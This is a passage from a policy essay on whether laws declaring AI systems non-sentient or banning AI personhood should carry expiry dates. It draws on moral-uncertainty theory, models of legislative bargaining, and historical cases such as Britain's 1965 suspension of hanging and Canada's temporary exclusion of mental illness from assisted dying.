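For a law declaring that AI systems cannot feel, these answers can serve as a rough value of p. The illustrative p of 0.25 matches the researchers' median for 2034, and using their average instead would raise the net gain from 1.75 to 3.82. With their median for 2024, the sunset clause would produce a net loss of 3.77. If the other inputs stay fixed, the clause produces a net gain once p exceeds about 17 percent. The declaration will also apply to the systems of the 2030s, so a legislator who feels sure that today's chatbots have no feelings should not base p on that confidence.

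The survey is a weaker guide to a ban on AI personhood, because the case for a ban doesn't depend only on whether AI systems can feel. Respondents in both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and rights to things like energy and updates, even for AI systems they were confident had subjective experience. They were more inclined to say that such systems deserved legal protection and the kind of care people give pets.

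Both groups gave a median chance of 60 percent that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. That question had no deadline and did not cover whether the evidence would satisfy a legislature, so q for a ten-year sunset clause should be lower than 0.6, possibly much lower.

Dreksler and colleagues consider the forecasts more useful for understanding attitudes than for predicting technology. AI researchers may mean something different by these mental terms than philosophers and neuroscientists do, and few respondents had thought much about the subject before. People may also be more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain. AI systems have changed a great deal since May 2024. A legislature could commission a better survey for very little money, with specialists in consciousness among the respondents and questions tied to the law's expiry date, but it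 would still be collecting opinions about a question that no experiment has yet answered.

### When the doubt is moral

Legislators who agreed that an AI system felt pain might still disagree about the size of L. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) defends the best-developed method for such cases. It uses "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory. A legislator using the method multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her confidence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If she thinks it 20 percent likely that AI suffering matters as much as animal suffering, and 80 percent likely that it doesn't matter at all, she gives it a fifth of the weight of animal suffering. If she acted only on the likelier view, she would give it no weight.

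They apply the same reasoning to the value of learning about morality. In their example, a foundation has $10 million to give. It can save lives from malaria, at $100 per year of healthy life, or fund campaigns that free 3,800 hens from cages for every $100. The foundation's leader is 99 percent sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value, and gives a 1 percent chance to the view that freeing a hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On her present beliefs, the malaria grant is worth 100,000 healthy human years and the hen grant 38,000, so she should choose the malaria grant.

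But if she could find out for certain which view was right, there is a 1 percent chance that she would switch to the hens and do additional good equivalent to 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years to her, or $3.7 million. Real moral inquiry is less reliable. If philosophical argument supports the correct view 90 percent of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million, and at 75 percent, about $300,000. At 70 percent it is worth nothing, because even if the argument supported the hens, she would be only 2.3 percent confident that they matter, which is too little to change the grant.

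The same cut-off applies to a renewal vote. An inquiry into the moral status of AI might shift opinion a little without changing any legislator's vote, in which case it adds nothing to the value of the sunset clause. Whether the inquiry can change a vote depends on how reliable it is and how firmly legislators hold their present views.

Expected choiceworthiness also requires that different moral theories measure value on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues think this is straightforward when two theories differ only over who counts. A legislator who is sure that all humans count but unsure about sentient machines can hold the value of a human life constant and ask how much value the machines would add. Forcing each theory onto the same range would be a mistake. In one of their examples, the world contains 100 humans and 800 animals. One theory gives each animal half the value of a human,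 and the other gives animals no value. If both theories had to run from 0 to 100, the 100 humans would be worth 20 under the first theory and 100 under the second, even though the theories agree about the value of humans.

Many legislative disputes are more complicated. One legislator may hold that moral status comes from bearing the image of God, as the sponsor of Ohio's bill does, and another that it comes from the capacity to suffer. It is unclear how a wrong under the first view compares in size with a wrong under the second. For theories that resist comparison, MacAskill and colleagues replace the calculation with forms of voting that rank or score the options under each theory and weight each theory by one's confidence in it. These methods can help legislators choose between drafts of a bill, but they do not give a value for L in the formula.

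A theory on which the stakes are enormous can also outweigh all the others. If companies could copy a sentient AI system a million times, a mistake about its status might be a million times worse. With p at only 0.01, the sunset clause loses 3.77 when L is 100 but gains about 16 when L is 10,000. A drafter who gets such a result should check whether it depends mainly on one very uncertain number, and should hesitate to present it to a committee as an estimate.

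The most serious objection is that a moral question may be no clearer in ten years. In the economists' model, the uncertainty ends by the second period because the forest's value is known by then. But philosophers have argued about the status of animals for centuries, and on some points they are no nearer to agreement. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a change of mind by looking at how often people who studied a question in the past changed their view and how much difference it made. They also consider the objection that such changes may show overconfidence instead of progress.

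A legislature could apply the same test to its own history. If it has changed its mind on comparable moral questions about once in forty years, it should not expect the next change to come within a ten-year term. It should also ask whether earlier changes followed new arguments and evidence or only a change of majority. A sunset clause makes it easier for a new majority to drop its predecessors' moral position. Some people would value that on democratic grounds, but it counts as a gain in the formula only if the new position is more likely to be right.

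The calculation is therefore useful mainly where moral doubt is partly doubt about facts. Many people would change their view of AI systems if scientists found good evidence that the systems could suffer, and they might find it within a decade. People who would deny moral status to a machine whatever it felt don't have this reason to want a set date for revisiting the law, though they may accept one as part of a compromise.

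### Whether waiting keeps the option open

Option value can also be an argument for passing no law at all. Rinehart (2025) makes this case in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. Rinehart argues that the law's lag behind AI, a common complaint, can be a reason to hold back, because regulators who have not yet acted keep what finance theorists call a real option, the right to act later when they know more. The benefit of a new rule should therefore exceed the value of the flexibility it removes.

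He adds that consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law already apply to AI, so waiting does not leave it unregulated. He concedes that keeping the regulators' option open leaves companies uncertain, and that they often ask for legislation to end the uncertainty. But he thinks badly drafted state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does.

This is a good argument against passing the personhood bans, because a ban that nobody repeals would remove the option of deciding later. It is weaker as a general rule, because it assumes that passing a law is hard to reverse and that waiting is not. The OECD chapter points out that climate policy can be irreversible in two ways. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but if governments delay, the damage to the climate may also be impossible to undo. In such a case, a decision-maker has to compare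 the two losses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain when delay closes off options. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and ask which of the resulting problems can wait until far more capable AI systems can help. They think some can wait, since there is little point in searching for new drugs without AI if AI will soon do it much better. But other problems will arise before that help is available, and for some the chance to act will pass early.

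MacAskill and Moorhouse name the treatment of digital minds among the problems where the chance to act may close early. One reason to act early is that the first rules in a field may last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Institutions and treaties also take years to set up, and better technology may not speed up the negotiations much. Finally, people find it easier to agree on fair terms before they know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power that advanced AI brings to a one in five chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

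Their argument depends on a forecast of very fast progress, and it concerns the world's readiness for that progress, not state legislatures. But the point about agreeing early does not depend on the forecast. Few businesses today depend on a particular answer to whether AI systems can suffer. If companies come to run millions of systems whose moral status is in doubt, a legislature that waited for certainty will face an industry with a great deal to lose.

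An early ban on personhood could set the pattern for other states as easily as an early protection could. This makes the content of the first laws more important and strengthens the case for an expiry date on any law that a legislature feels it cannot postpone. Rinehart's objection to acting early is also weaker against a temporary law, because the legislature recovers most of its flexibility when the law expires.

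Rinehart differs most from MacAskill and Moorhouse over harm that people notice too late. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That may be right when people can still stop the harm after detecting it, but it fails when the first clear sign is the harm itself. The suffering of an AI system would be such a case if it went on for years before anyone could establish that it was real.

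A legislature can wait to declare that no AI system can feel, because nobody loses a protection in the meantime. Delaying a rule against gratuitous cruelty to systems that might feel is riskier, since a later law could not undo what had already happened to them. Few people would oppose repealing such a rule, so legislators could also let it expire if the evidence suggested that these systems do not feel.

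## Writing an expiry date: the default, the length and the renewal vote

The drafter of an expiry clause must decide what the law will be if nobody acts, how long the law should run and who must vote to continue it. These choices affect several inputs to the formula for a sunset clause, including the chance that evidence arrives in time and the chance that a sound law lapses by accident.

### How an expiry date changes who decides

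Gersen argues that a temporary law shifts control from today's majority to a later one, because the law ends unless legislators renew it. The first majority may accept the risk that the law will lapse because a temporary law is usually easier to pass.

Gersen doubts that temporary laws take more work overall than permanent ones, even though legislators must vote again to renew them. Legislators also spend effort attacking and defending laws between votes, and opponents have little reason to seek repeal in the second year of a law that will expire in the third.

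The later majority also has newer information. Gersen argues that this makes a good decision more likely when a correct answer exists and the first decision had a real chance of being wrong. He contrasts these cases with votes that only add up preferences. Legislators who disagree about whether AI systems can feel are trying to answer a question that has a correct answer, but those who would deny a machine moral status no matter what it felt are not.

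Gersen sees two further benefits. People often overestimate a risk when it is new and vivid, and a temporary law lets legislators respond without committing their successors to an overreaction. Temporary laws also discourage companies, which tend to know more than legislators about their own products, from misleading the legislature, because they risk punishment at renewal. He compares temporary lawmaking to venture capital, where investors fund a project in stages and can abandon it at any stage, but investors can usually set clearer milestones than a legislature can. All these benefits shrink if legislators examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary.

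### What the law will be if nobody acts

When a temporary law expires, the earlier law may not come back. If the temporary law only added a rule, that rule disappears and the rest of the law applies as before. But if it repealed an older statute, that statute may stay repealed. Under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, for example, the expiry of a temporary Act does not normally revive law that was no longer in force. A drafter who wants the older text back should say so in the clause.

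The clause also has to cover matters that began while the law was in force. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was to run for five years and then to the end of the next session of Congress, and it allowed bankruptcy cases already under way to be completed after it expired. Congress repealed the Act after three years, so nobody needed this provision. A temporary ban on AI systems owning property would need similar wording for disputes already in court when it expired.

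The drafter should then ask who would benefit if the provision lapsed, and whether they could block its renewal. If Ohio's declaration that AI systems cannot feel lapsed, courts could consider the question again, but no AI system would gain a right, so few people would benefit from blocking renewal. But owners would be free of the bill's duty to oversee AI systems if that duty lapsed, so they would have a reason to delay a renewal bill until it expired.

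Letting a declaration expire could also mislead people. Opponents of the Ohio declaration might argue that the General Assembly had accepted that some AI systems can feel by letting it expire. One sentence in the clause could prevent this by stating that expiry implies no finding either way.

### When legislators renew, amend or drop a law

The default also affects whether legislators will renew. Jason Oh, a law professor, offers a framework for studying renewal in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015). It draws on the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's 1998 model, which places lawmakers on a line and assumes that each prefers the policy closest to their own position. The pivotal lawmakers are those whose consent a bill needs. In the federal version, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the middle legislator proposes a bill or accepts the existing law. The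 senator whose vote would complete the three fifths needed to end debate decides whether the bill goes forward. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto.

In an invented example of such a model, 0 stands for strong legal protection of AI systems and 10 for a law that denies them any legal status. The current law is at 7, and if it lapsed, the legal position would return to 3.

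Suppose first that a single chamber has five members, at 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and that a simple majority can pass any amendment. If the law is permanent, the members at 1, 4 and 5 will move it from 7 to 5. If it is about to expire, the members at 5, 8 and 9 will pass a new law at 5 to avoid ending up at 3. The result is the same, so the expiry date matters only because passing a bill takes time and effort, which are not included in the model.

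A second chamber and a governor change this. Suppose the middle senator stands at 6 and the governor at 8, nobody can override a veto, and the House writes the bill, which the Senate and governor accept or reject. The outcome then depends on the House's middle member.

| Position of the House's middle member | Permanent law at 7 | Temporary law, if the House can amend it | Temporary law, if the vote is yes or no |
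|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays at 7 | Lapses to 3 | Lapses to 3 |
| 4 | Stays at 7 | Amended to 4 | Lapses to 3 |
| 6 | Stays at 7 | Amended to 6 | Renewed at 7 |
| 7 | Stays at 7 | Renewed at 7 | Renewed at 7 |

The permanent law survives in every row because the governor will veto any bill that weakens it. Under the temporary law, a veto would move the policy to 3, which the governor likes even less, so the House can insist on a weaker version. After a veto, the law is whatever it would have been if nobody had acted. A governor at 2 could therefore end the temporary law without either house by vetoing its renewal, but would need both houses to remove the permanent one. A second chamber can block bills in the same way. If two thirds of each house are ready to override, the governor's position matters less, and the pivotal lawmaker is the one whose vote completes the two thirds.

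The default can also affect how legislators vote when they can only renew a law or let it lapse. A House member whose preferred policy is 4 would let a law at 7 lapse if policy then moved to 3, but would renew it if policy then moved to 0. Sponsors who want a temporary law to last can therefore choose a default that most later legislators would find unacceptable. For example, they could put the declaration about sentience and the oversight duty under one expiry date, so that legislators could not drop the declaration without also losing the oversight duty.

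State legislatures have pivotal members of their own. *Filibustering in the States* (Curry and Oldham, 2024) describes what happened after South Carolina's House passed a total abortion ban in February 2023. Ending debate in the state's Senate takes 26 of its 46 members or 60 percent of those present. Four attempts to end debate failed although a majority supported the ban, and the Senate passed a six-week ban instead. A rule like this protects existing law against a narrow majority, but if that law is about to expire, the rule helps its opponents block renewal.

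In the US system, lawmakers can change a policy only if the president and majorities in both houses want to move it in the same direction. In a later paper, *Will tax reform be stable?*, Oh (2017) infers that extreme policies are less stable than moderate ones, because more lawmakers want to move them the same way. He rates a 28 percent top rate of income tax as fairly stable but the same rate on capital gains as unstable, because it lies far to the left of most of Congress. This suggests that an expiry date adds least to a law that nearly every later legislator will dislike, since they could probably change it anyway. Oklahoma's House passed its ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, so the ban was not extreme by that chamber's standards, and a drafter shouldn't assume it will be unstable.

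The model takes each lawmaker's position as fixed, but lawmakers may also consider how today's vote will affect later ones. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) analyses what happens when today's policy becomes the starting point for tomorrow's bargaining. Lawmakers then vote in a more polarised way than their views alone would explain, and the effect is stronger where the rules require broad agreement. A legislator may reject a tolerable compromise because it would be hard to undo later. An expiry date should ease that worry if the law names a fixed default, because the compromise will not become the next starting point.

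### How long the law should run

The length of the term depends first on when useful evidence might arrive. Suppose evidence that would reveal a mistake has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has arrived is then about 19 percent after four years, 26 percent after six and 40 percent after ten. With the illustrative inputs used earlier and a 5 percent chance of accidental lapse, a four-year clause produces a net loss, a six-year clause roughly breaks even and a ten-year clause produces a net gain. But a longer term leaves a mistaken law in force for longer, and the formula does not count that harm.

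A long term also weakens the effect that Gersen describes. He expects interest groups to lobby early in a ten-year term as though the law were permanent. He reasons that a law's value to a group is the sum of its future benefits, with later years discounted. At a discount of 3 percent a year, and if nobody repeals or renews the law, three years of it are worth about 9 percent of having it forever, ten years about 26 percent and twenty years about 46 percent. A law's opponents therefore gain much less from a twenty-year limit than from a three-year one.

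Elections set a practical minimum for how long the law should last. If it expires before the next election, the legislators who passed it will decide on renewal, and their views are unlikely to have changed much. In Ohio, voters elect the whole House every two years and the governor every four, so a law that lasts at least four years allows for a change in both. Ohio's legislature ends its two-year session in December, and a law that expired then would leave renewal to outgoing members in their last weeks. An expiry date in the following summer would give new members some months to study the evidence.

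People who plan around a law need it to last long enough to justify their investment, or at least need to be able to predict its renewal. *Nothing Is Certain Except Death and Taxes*, a Federal Reserve paper, examines the US tax credit for research and development, which Congress extended ten times between 1996 and 2015 before making it permanent. Share prices of companies that claimed the credit suggest that investors anticipated the extensions, so companies could plan around the credit even while it was temporary. But a temporary law that everyone expects to continue works much like a permanent one, and its expiry date no longer prompts a real decision.

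Few people make long-term investments that depend on a declaration that AI systems cannot feel, so protecting those who rely on it is a weak reason to give it a long term. That reason is stronger for rules about who pays when an AI system causes harm, because companies and insurers build those rules into prices and contracts. A ten-year term for the declaration is hard to justify unless someone is studying the question in the meantime.

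### What people can learn by living under a law

A temporary law can sometimes produce the evidence that legislators need. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2014) illustrates this with smoking in restaurants. If 95 percent of a city's restaurants allow smoking, that may be what owners and customers want, or it may be left over from a time when almost everyone tolerated smoke. In the second case, no single owner gains by banning smoking, yet an arrangement in which only 10 percent of restaurants allow it might be just as stable, and more people might prefer it.

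Suppose the city bans restaurant smoking for two years and then lets the ban expire. If a second stable pattern exists, smoking will return to some restaurants but settle at a low level, which the city can then observe. If smoking climbs back to 95 percent, the premise of the ban was wrong, but the city will have kept a bad rule for two years rather than indefinitely. A permanent scheme that licensed exactly the right share of restaurants would be better than a temporary ban, but officials would have to know that share in advance. A temporary ban may also require owners to change their arrangements twice.

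Their case study is a temporary smoking ban in Champaign. The useful comparison is how many places allowed smoking before the ban and after it ended. A lasting fall would fit the theory, and a full return to the old level would count against it. One city is weak evidence either way, because smoking may have been declining everywhere, neighbouring towns may have had their own bans, and owners who expected another ban may have stayed smoke-free to avoid changing again. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar cities that never had a ban.

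The idea applies only partly to laws on AI. A temporary ban on AI personhood would show how companies and courts behave under it. Researchers could check whether companies in states without a ban blame their AI systems for accidents more often than companies in states with one, as the bans' sponsors fear. They could also check whether judges use the ban to dismiss claims that have nothing to do with personhood.

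None of this would reveal whether an AI system has experiences. The smoking experiment works because the city wants to know what people will choose after trying the alternative, and it can observe their choices. Whether a system can feel does not depend on how people behave after ten years of treating it as though it cannot. The law might even make the evidence worse. If developers trained their models to deny having feelings in order to match the law, the denials would reflect that training rather than whether the models have feelings.

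The effects of a temporary law can outlast it, which is useful against smoking but a further danger here. Ginsburg and colleagues argue that a ban can change what restaurant owners find easy to imagine, so the new pattern lasts after the ban ends. If it does last, that is some evidence that it suits the people involved, since smokers and non-smokers can both go to other restaurants. AI systems would have no comparable say in how people treat them. If people went on treating them as unfeeling objects after the declaration lapsed, this might only show that people had got used to doing so.

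### The renewal vote

Passing a new statute is the hardest way to renew a law, because it needs both houses and usually the governor's signature. It also lets legislators amend the law. In the example above, the House member at 4 would pass a weaker version, but would let the law lapse if the only choice were yes or no.

A resolution of each chamber is quicker and leaves out the executive, but it normally offers only a yes-or-no choice. Britain used this method for its suspension of hanging in 1965. American drafters have less freedom because the US Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Many state constitutions have similar requirements, so a drafter should first check that a resolution would be valid.

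The majority required for renewal is a separate choice. If renewal takes 60 percent of each house, slightly more than 40 percent of one house can end the law. That may suit a declaration about who can suffer, because a state arguably should not keep an official answer that many of its legislators reject. The same threshold would be reckless for a duty to keep dangerous AI systems under control. If an ordinary statute sets the threshold, a simple majority that can pass a bill can repeal the threshold before the renewal vote.

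Finally, the drafter must decide whether renewal makes the law permanent or starts another term. Congress renewed most of the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the attacks of September 2001, in March 2006, after extending their deadline by three months. It let the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. For an unsettled moral question, another fixed term is usually better, since one renewal vote seldom removes the doubt that justified the original expiry date. But repeated terms do not guarantee that legislators will think about the question afresh. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely hard to repeal.

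### Sunset and sunrise clauses in AI law

Kevin Frazier, who wants AI law to leave room for rapid innovation, sees sunset clauses mainly as a way to keep misguided rules from becoming hard to change. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, he notes that legislators can set the clause's evaluation period, criteria and voting threshold, and decide whether renewal is temporary or permanent. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a rule with an expiry date "must earn renewal with evidence".

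That standard suits a rule whose effects people can measure, such as a duty to audit AI systems. Supporters of a declaration of non-sentience would find it very hard to meet, because they would need evidence that no AI system can feel, including kinds nobody has built yet. A drafter who wrote that standard into the law would in effect be choosing to let the declaration lapse. Sponsors would probably notice this and refuse, so a bare expiry date may be the most that both sides can accept.

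Frazier acknowledges that sunset clauses can fail. Sponsors may win over opponents by promising an honest review, but the temporary law can become permanent if the political mood shifts or the evaluation leaves out critical information. If the criteria are vague, companies cannot tell whether the law will last or how far to adapt to it. He proposes that AI researchers and university law centres help write the criteria and serve as independent evaluators. This would do more to clarify the criteria than to stop temporary laws from becoming permanent, since a legislature can ignore even a good evaluation.

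A sunrise clause delays a law's duties so that they don't start before anyone is ready to enforce them. Frazier's example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind its deadlines for writing rules, so a court postponed their enforcement. He thinks legislators could have avoided this by delaying the duties until the agency had hired enough staff. If a law has both clauses, the sunset term should start when the duties do. If a five-year term instead starts when the governor signs the bill, and the agency needs three years to prepare, legislators will have only two years of experience to judge at renewal.

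A sunrise clause of this kind adds nothing to a declaration about sentience, because no agency has to enforce the declaration. It could be harmful when attached to a duty to control AI systems, because a legislature that disliked the duty could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the agency. Setting a latest start date would limit that risk.

Dickinson and Frazier expect American legislators to make little use of such tools, because adaptive laws require legislators to pay for evaluations and explain why they changed their minds, while voters reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most questions to judges applying general rules on negligence and defective products. Judges can handle many injuries caused by AI systems this way, but those rules compensate people and do not settle whether an AI system can be wronged. The political objection is also weaker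 against a plain expiry date than against reviews and sunrise conditions, because an expiry date puts almost no burden on its sponsors until it arrives.

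## What happened when laws on hanging, assisted dying and cloning carried expiry dates

Great Britain suspended hanging for murder in 1965, California banned human cloning for five years from 1998, and Canada in 2021 set an end date for its ban on assisted dying for mental illness alone. All three legislatures had moral as well as factual doubts. Their experience gives some idea of whether an expiry date brings new evidence, a settled decision or only delay.

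### Hanging in Great Britain

British politicians had considered suspending hanging long before 1965. A parliamentary committee recommended a five-year suspension in 1930, and the House of Commons voted for a suspension in 1948, but the House of Lords rejected it. As a compromise, the Homicide Act of 1957 kept hanging only for some kinds of murder, such as murder by shooting, murder in the course of theft and the murder of a police officer. A Royal Commission had already concluded, after more than four years of work, that no such division could work in practice. Under the Act, a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage could hang if he used a gun but not if he used a hatchet, and a poisoner who planned a murder for an inheritance could not hang at all.

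The Labour MP Sydney Silverman then introduced a bill to abolish hanging for murder outright. In December 1964 the Commons backed it in principle by 355 votes to 170, on a free vote, with no party instructions to members. The original bill had no expiry date. In a later Lords debate, officially recorded in UK Parliament's *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty) Act*, Lord Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor and a leading abolitionist, described how it got one.

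Henry Brooke, a Conservative former Home Secretary, proposed the expiry clause at half past ten one morning, less than four hours after an all-night sitting had ended. Silverman was in Canada giving a speech, no other abolitionist seemed to be in the room, and the clause passed. Silverman expected to remove it at the next stage, but the government told him there was no time for a contested debate. James Callaghan, the Home Secretary in 1969, described the clause's origin differently in the Commons debate published by UK Parliament, saying that Parliament had deliberately agreed to take "a last look" before hanging disappeared. If Gardiner was right, the clause owed at least as much to poor attendance at one meeting as to any general wish for a trial period.

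Under Brooke's clause, the abolition Act would expire on 31 July 1970 unless both Houses resolved otherwise. If it expired, the earlier law would operate again as if Parliament had never passed the Act. That earlier law was the Homicide Act, which hardly anyone wanted back. The Lord Chief Justice had said in 1965 that its results disgusted the judges. Brooke wanted Parliament to reconsider the question, but making the Homicide Act the default made it harder for later members to vote against abolition.

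Gardiner had tried to reverse the default when the bill reached the Lords, but his amendment lost by four votes. It would have continued the suspension after July 1970 until both Houses resolved to bring hanging back, so Parliament could have waited for as much evidence as it liked.

The clause also did not allow a short extension. Parliament can change a statute by resolution only in the way that an earlier Act permits, and government lawyers advised that Brooke's clause let Parliament decide only that the Act would not expire. Other statutes were more flexible. The Air Corporations Act 1967, for example, allowed certain provisions to continue permanently or for a further fixed period.

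Some Conservative MPs proposed extending the suspension to July 1973, but the Speaker did not select their amendment for a vote. Sir Myer Galpern, a Labour MP, complained that this left members who simply wanted more information with no suitable way to vote. Before the deadline, Parliament could still have passed a new Act to extend the suspension or replace the Homicide Act, so MPs had more options than ministers suggested.

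### What the murder figures could show

The factual question was whether hanging deterred murderers. Callaghan told the Commons that police in England and Wales had recorded 135 murders in both 1957 and 1965, the year of the Act. The figures for the next three years were 122, 154 and 148. He concluded that the murder rate had stayed remarkably stable.

With so few murders a year, a rise or fall of less than about a tenth after abolition would have been hard to detect, even if nothing else in society had changed. If murders occur independently at a steady rate of about 140 a year, chance will typically move the annual count by about 12 in either direction. The average for the three full years after abolition was 141, with an uncertainty of about 7 from chance.

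Gardiner made the same point with Scottish figures. Scotland averaged 12 murders a year both from 1916 to 1928, when executions took place, and from 1929 to 1941, when there were none. Yet the yearly count ranged from 6 to 19 in the first period and from 8 to 19 in the second. Abolitionists had argued in 1965 that Parliament would need ten years of figures. It had fewer than five, because the Act became law only in November 1965. The police also needed time to correct each year's figures as courts reclassified some deaths as accidents, suicides or manslaughter, so ministers had three years of corrected figures by the time of the vote. Gardiner called them "quite inconclusive".

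Supporters of hanging did have one statistic in their favour. Home Office statisticians estimated that the murders for which the Homicide Act allowed hanging had risen from 67 in 1961–64 to 154 in 1965–68. Callaghan objected that the later figure was hypothetical, because nobody had tried those cases under the Homicide Act, and that the statisticians considered it too high. In the last two years the largest group were people who had shot someone and then killed themselves, and the threat of execution seems unlikely to have deterred many of them. But when a member asked how much too high the estimate was, Callaghan could not say. Neither the estimate nor his objections settled whether abolition had led to more murders.

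Callaghan held that the state's power to kill a citizen was so serious that anyone who wanted to restore it had to prove the need. He said he did not think the statistics played a dominant part in the argument. His position was a moral rule for deciding when the facts are in doubt, and a member who put the burden of proof on abolitionists instead could have accepted all his figures and voted the other way.

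### The complaint that the vote came too early

The government held the vote in December 1969, more than seven months before the deadline. The day before, Quintin Hogg, the Conservative spokesman on home affairs, moved a motion of censure (UK Parliament, *Capital Punishment*). He complained that ministers had given only eight days' notice and would not wait for the 1969 murder figures, which he expected by March. A new study of the statistics by Blom-Cooper and Morris had reached members only three days before the debate. David Winnick, a Labour member, asked whether anyone would decide on one more year's figures. Hogg replied that he knew many members of both Houses who did not want to make up their minds without them.

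Shirley Williams, the Home Office minister who answered Hogg, pointed out that the Act set a final date for the decision but no earliest date, and did not mention a five-year trial. Granting Hogg's request would also have added little evidence, since a fourth year of data would have reduced the uncertainty in the average from about 7 murders to about 6.

His better argument was that the result needed authority because Parliament was about to act against the wishes of much of the public. He thought undecided members should therefore be able to feel that they had seen all the available evidence. He also feared that the next Parliament would try to reverse a rushed decision, and that the country would "see-saw" between hanging and abolition. A drafter can avoid this dispute by setting an earliest date for the renewal vote or requiring the relevant figures to be published first.

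The Commons voted for permanent abolition by 343 to 185 on 16 December, according to Mancunian Matters' *On this day*. Two days later the Lords agreed by a majority of 46 and defeated a proposal to extend the suspension for three years, according to a BBC account reprinted in the Macau Daily Times. The leaders of all three main parties in the Commons voted for abolition, and Hogg voted against.

The 1966 general election had partly changed the membership of the House of Commons by the time of the second decision, but the result was almost the same. Abolition won 68 percent of the votes cast in December 1964 and 65 percent five years later.

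The public was much less favourable. In a Harris poll that Callaghan cited, 29 percent wanted hanging for all murders, 55 percent wanted it for some, and only 13 percent wanted abolition. The largest group wanted the kind of compromise that had failed in the Homicide Act. Wright (2010), in *Arguing for the Death Penalty*, concludes that members of Parliament controlled the process throughout and that the public had a negligible effect on their decisions. The extra vote that an expiry date gave Parliament did little to increase voters' influence over the outcome.

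The see-saw that Hogg feared did not happen. Wright reports that the Commons debated restoring capital punishment many times over the next thirty years and rejected it each time. It did so even though the number of murders rose a great deal. Twitchell (2009), in *The Politics of the Rope*, thinks the rise may have had little to do with abolition, because murder and other violent crime had already been increasing for years. The *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty) Act 1965* remains in force without its expiry clause.

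### Assisted dying for mental illness in Canada

Canada has allowed assisted dying since 2016 for people with a "grievous and irremediable medical condition". After a Quebec court ruling in 2019, the government proposed to extend eligibility to people who were not close to a natural death, but to exclude those whose only condition was a mental illness. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that Parliament added an expiry date to this exclusion while considering the bill. Senators who thought the exclusion discriminatory had asked for it to expire after eighteen months, and the government accepted two years.

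The temporary part of the law was a restriction. If Parliament did nothing, people whose only medical condition was a mental illness would become eligible for assisted dying. To keep them ineligible, Parliament had to pass a new bill before the restriction expired, which it did twice.

| Measure | End date of the exclusion | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-7, March 2021 | 17 March 2023 | Experts needed time to recommend safeguards |
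| Bill C-39, March 2023 | 17 March 2024 | Provinces and clinicians needed time to prepare, and ministers wanted to consider a parliamentary committee's report |
| Bill C-62, February 2024 | 17 March 2027 | A parliamentary committee and most provinces said the health system was not ready |
| Bill C-41, introduced October 2026 | None | Experts disagreed about when mental illness is incurable, and some communities lacked mental health care |

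Part of the doubt was factual. Doctors disagreed about whether they could tell that a patient's mental illness would never improve, and whether they could distinguish a considered request to die from suicidal thinking that the illness may cause. People also disagreed about whether it is fair to refuse someone with a mental illness an option open to someone with a physical one, and better diagnosis would not settle that.

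In 2023 and 2024 ministers attributed the delays mainly to the need for preparation, such as training clinicians and writing guidance. A deadline makes sense for that work because a government can finish it. By 2026 the main obstacle was a lack of consensus among experts, and nobody can promise that they will agree by a set date.

The exclusion also limited what Canada could learn from its own experience, because no assessor could approve a request based on mental illness alone. Researchers could still study the Netherlands and Belgium, which allow such requests, and Canadians who have both a mental disorder and an eligible illness. The Canadian Psychiatric Association (2026) points out that these Canadians have always been able to request assisted dying.

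A joint committee of MPs and senators took up the question again in March 2026. Its June report recommended that Canada "indefinitely exclude" people whose sole condition is mental illness from assisted dying (quoted in The Canadian Press, *Ottawa should 'indefinitely exclude' people with mental illness from MAID*, 2026). The committee found no consensus on prognosis or on how to tell a request for assisted dying from suicidality (Alberga, *Canadians with mental illness who saw MAID as an option feel abandoned*, 2026).

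Three senators on the committee rejected its conclusions. In *Dissenting Report*, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) object that more than two thirds of the 44 witnesses had publicly opposed the change. They add that the committee heard from few people who assess requests and few patients who wanted access, and that it heard a lot of opinion unsupported by peer-reviewed research. They wanted the government instead to ask the Supreme Court of Canada to clarify the law.

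The missing assessors are a more serious problem than the number of opposed witnesses. Assessors could have described how they judge a patient's capacity and prognosis in practice, which the committee most needed to know. Without that testimony, the report is weak evidence about whether safe assessment is possible. It may still describe the professional disagreement correctly, since many qualified people may in fact oppose the change.

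### From a temporary exclusion to an indefinite one

On 7 October 2026 Sean Fraser, the justice minister, announced that the government would follow the committee's advice. He told reporters that there was no perfect consensus but that this was the right approach "at this particular time" (Van Dyk, 2026, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*). He mentioned disagreement about when mental illness is incurable and the risk to people who cannot get adequate mental health care.

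That same day the House of Commons defeated a private member's bill proposing the same exclusion by 187 votes to 141 (Schadenberg, 2026, *Canadian Parliament Defeats Bill to Ban Euthanasia of Mentally Ill People*). Six weeks later it voted for the government's own bill by a much larger majority. Members' views on mental illness had probably changed little in between, so at least one of the votes must have reflected party strategy or the other contents of the bills.

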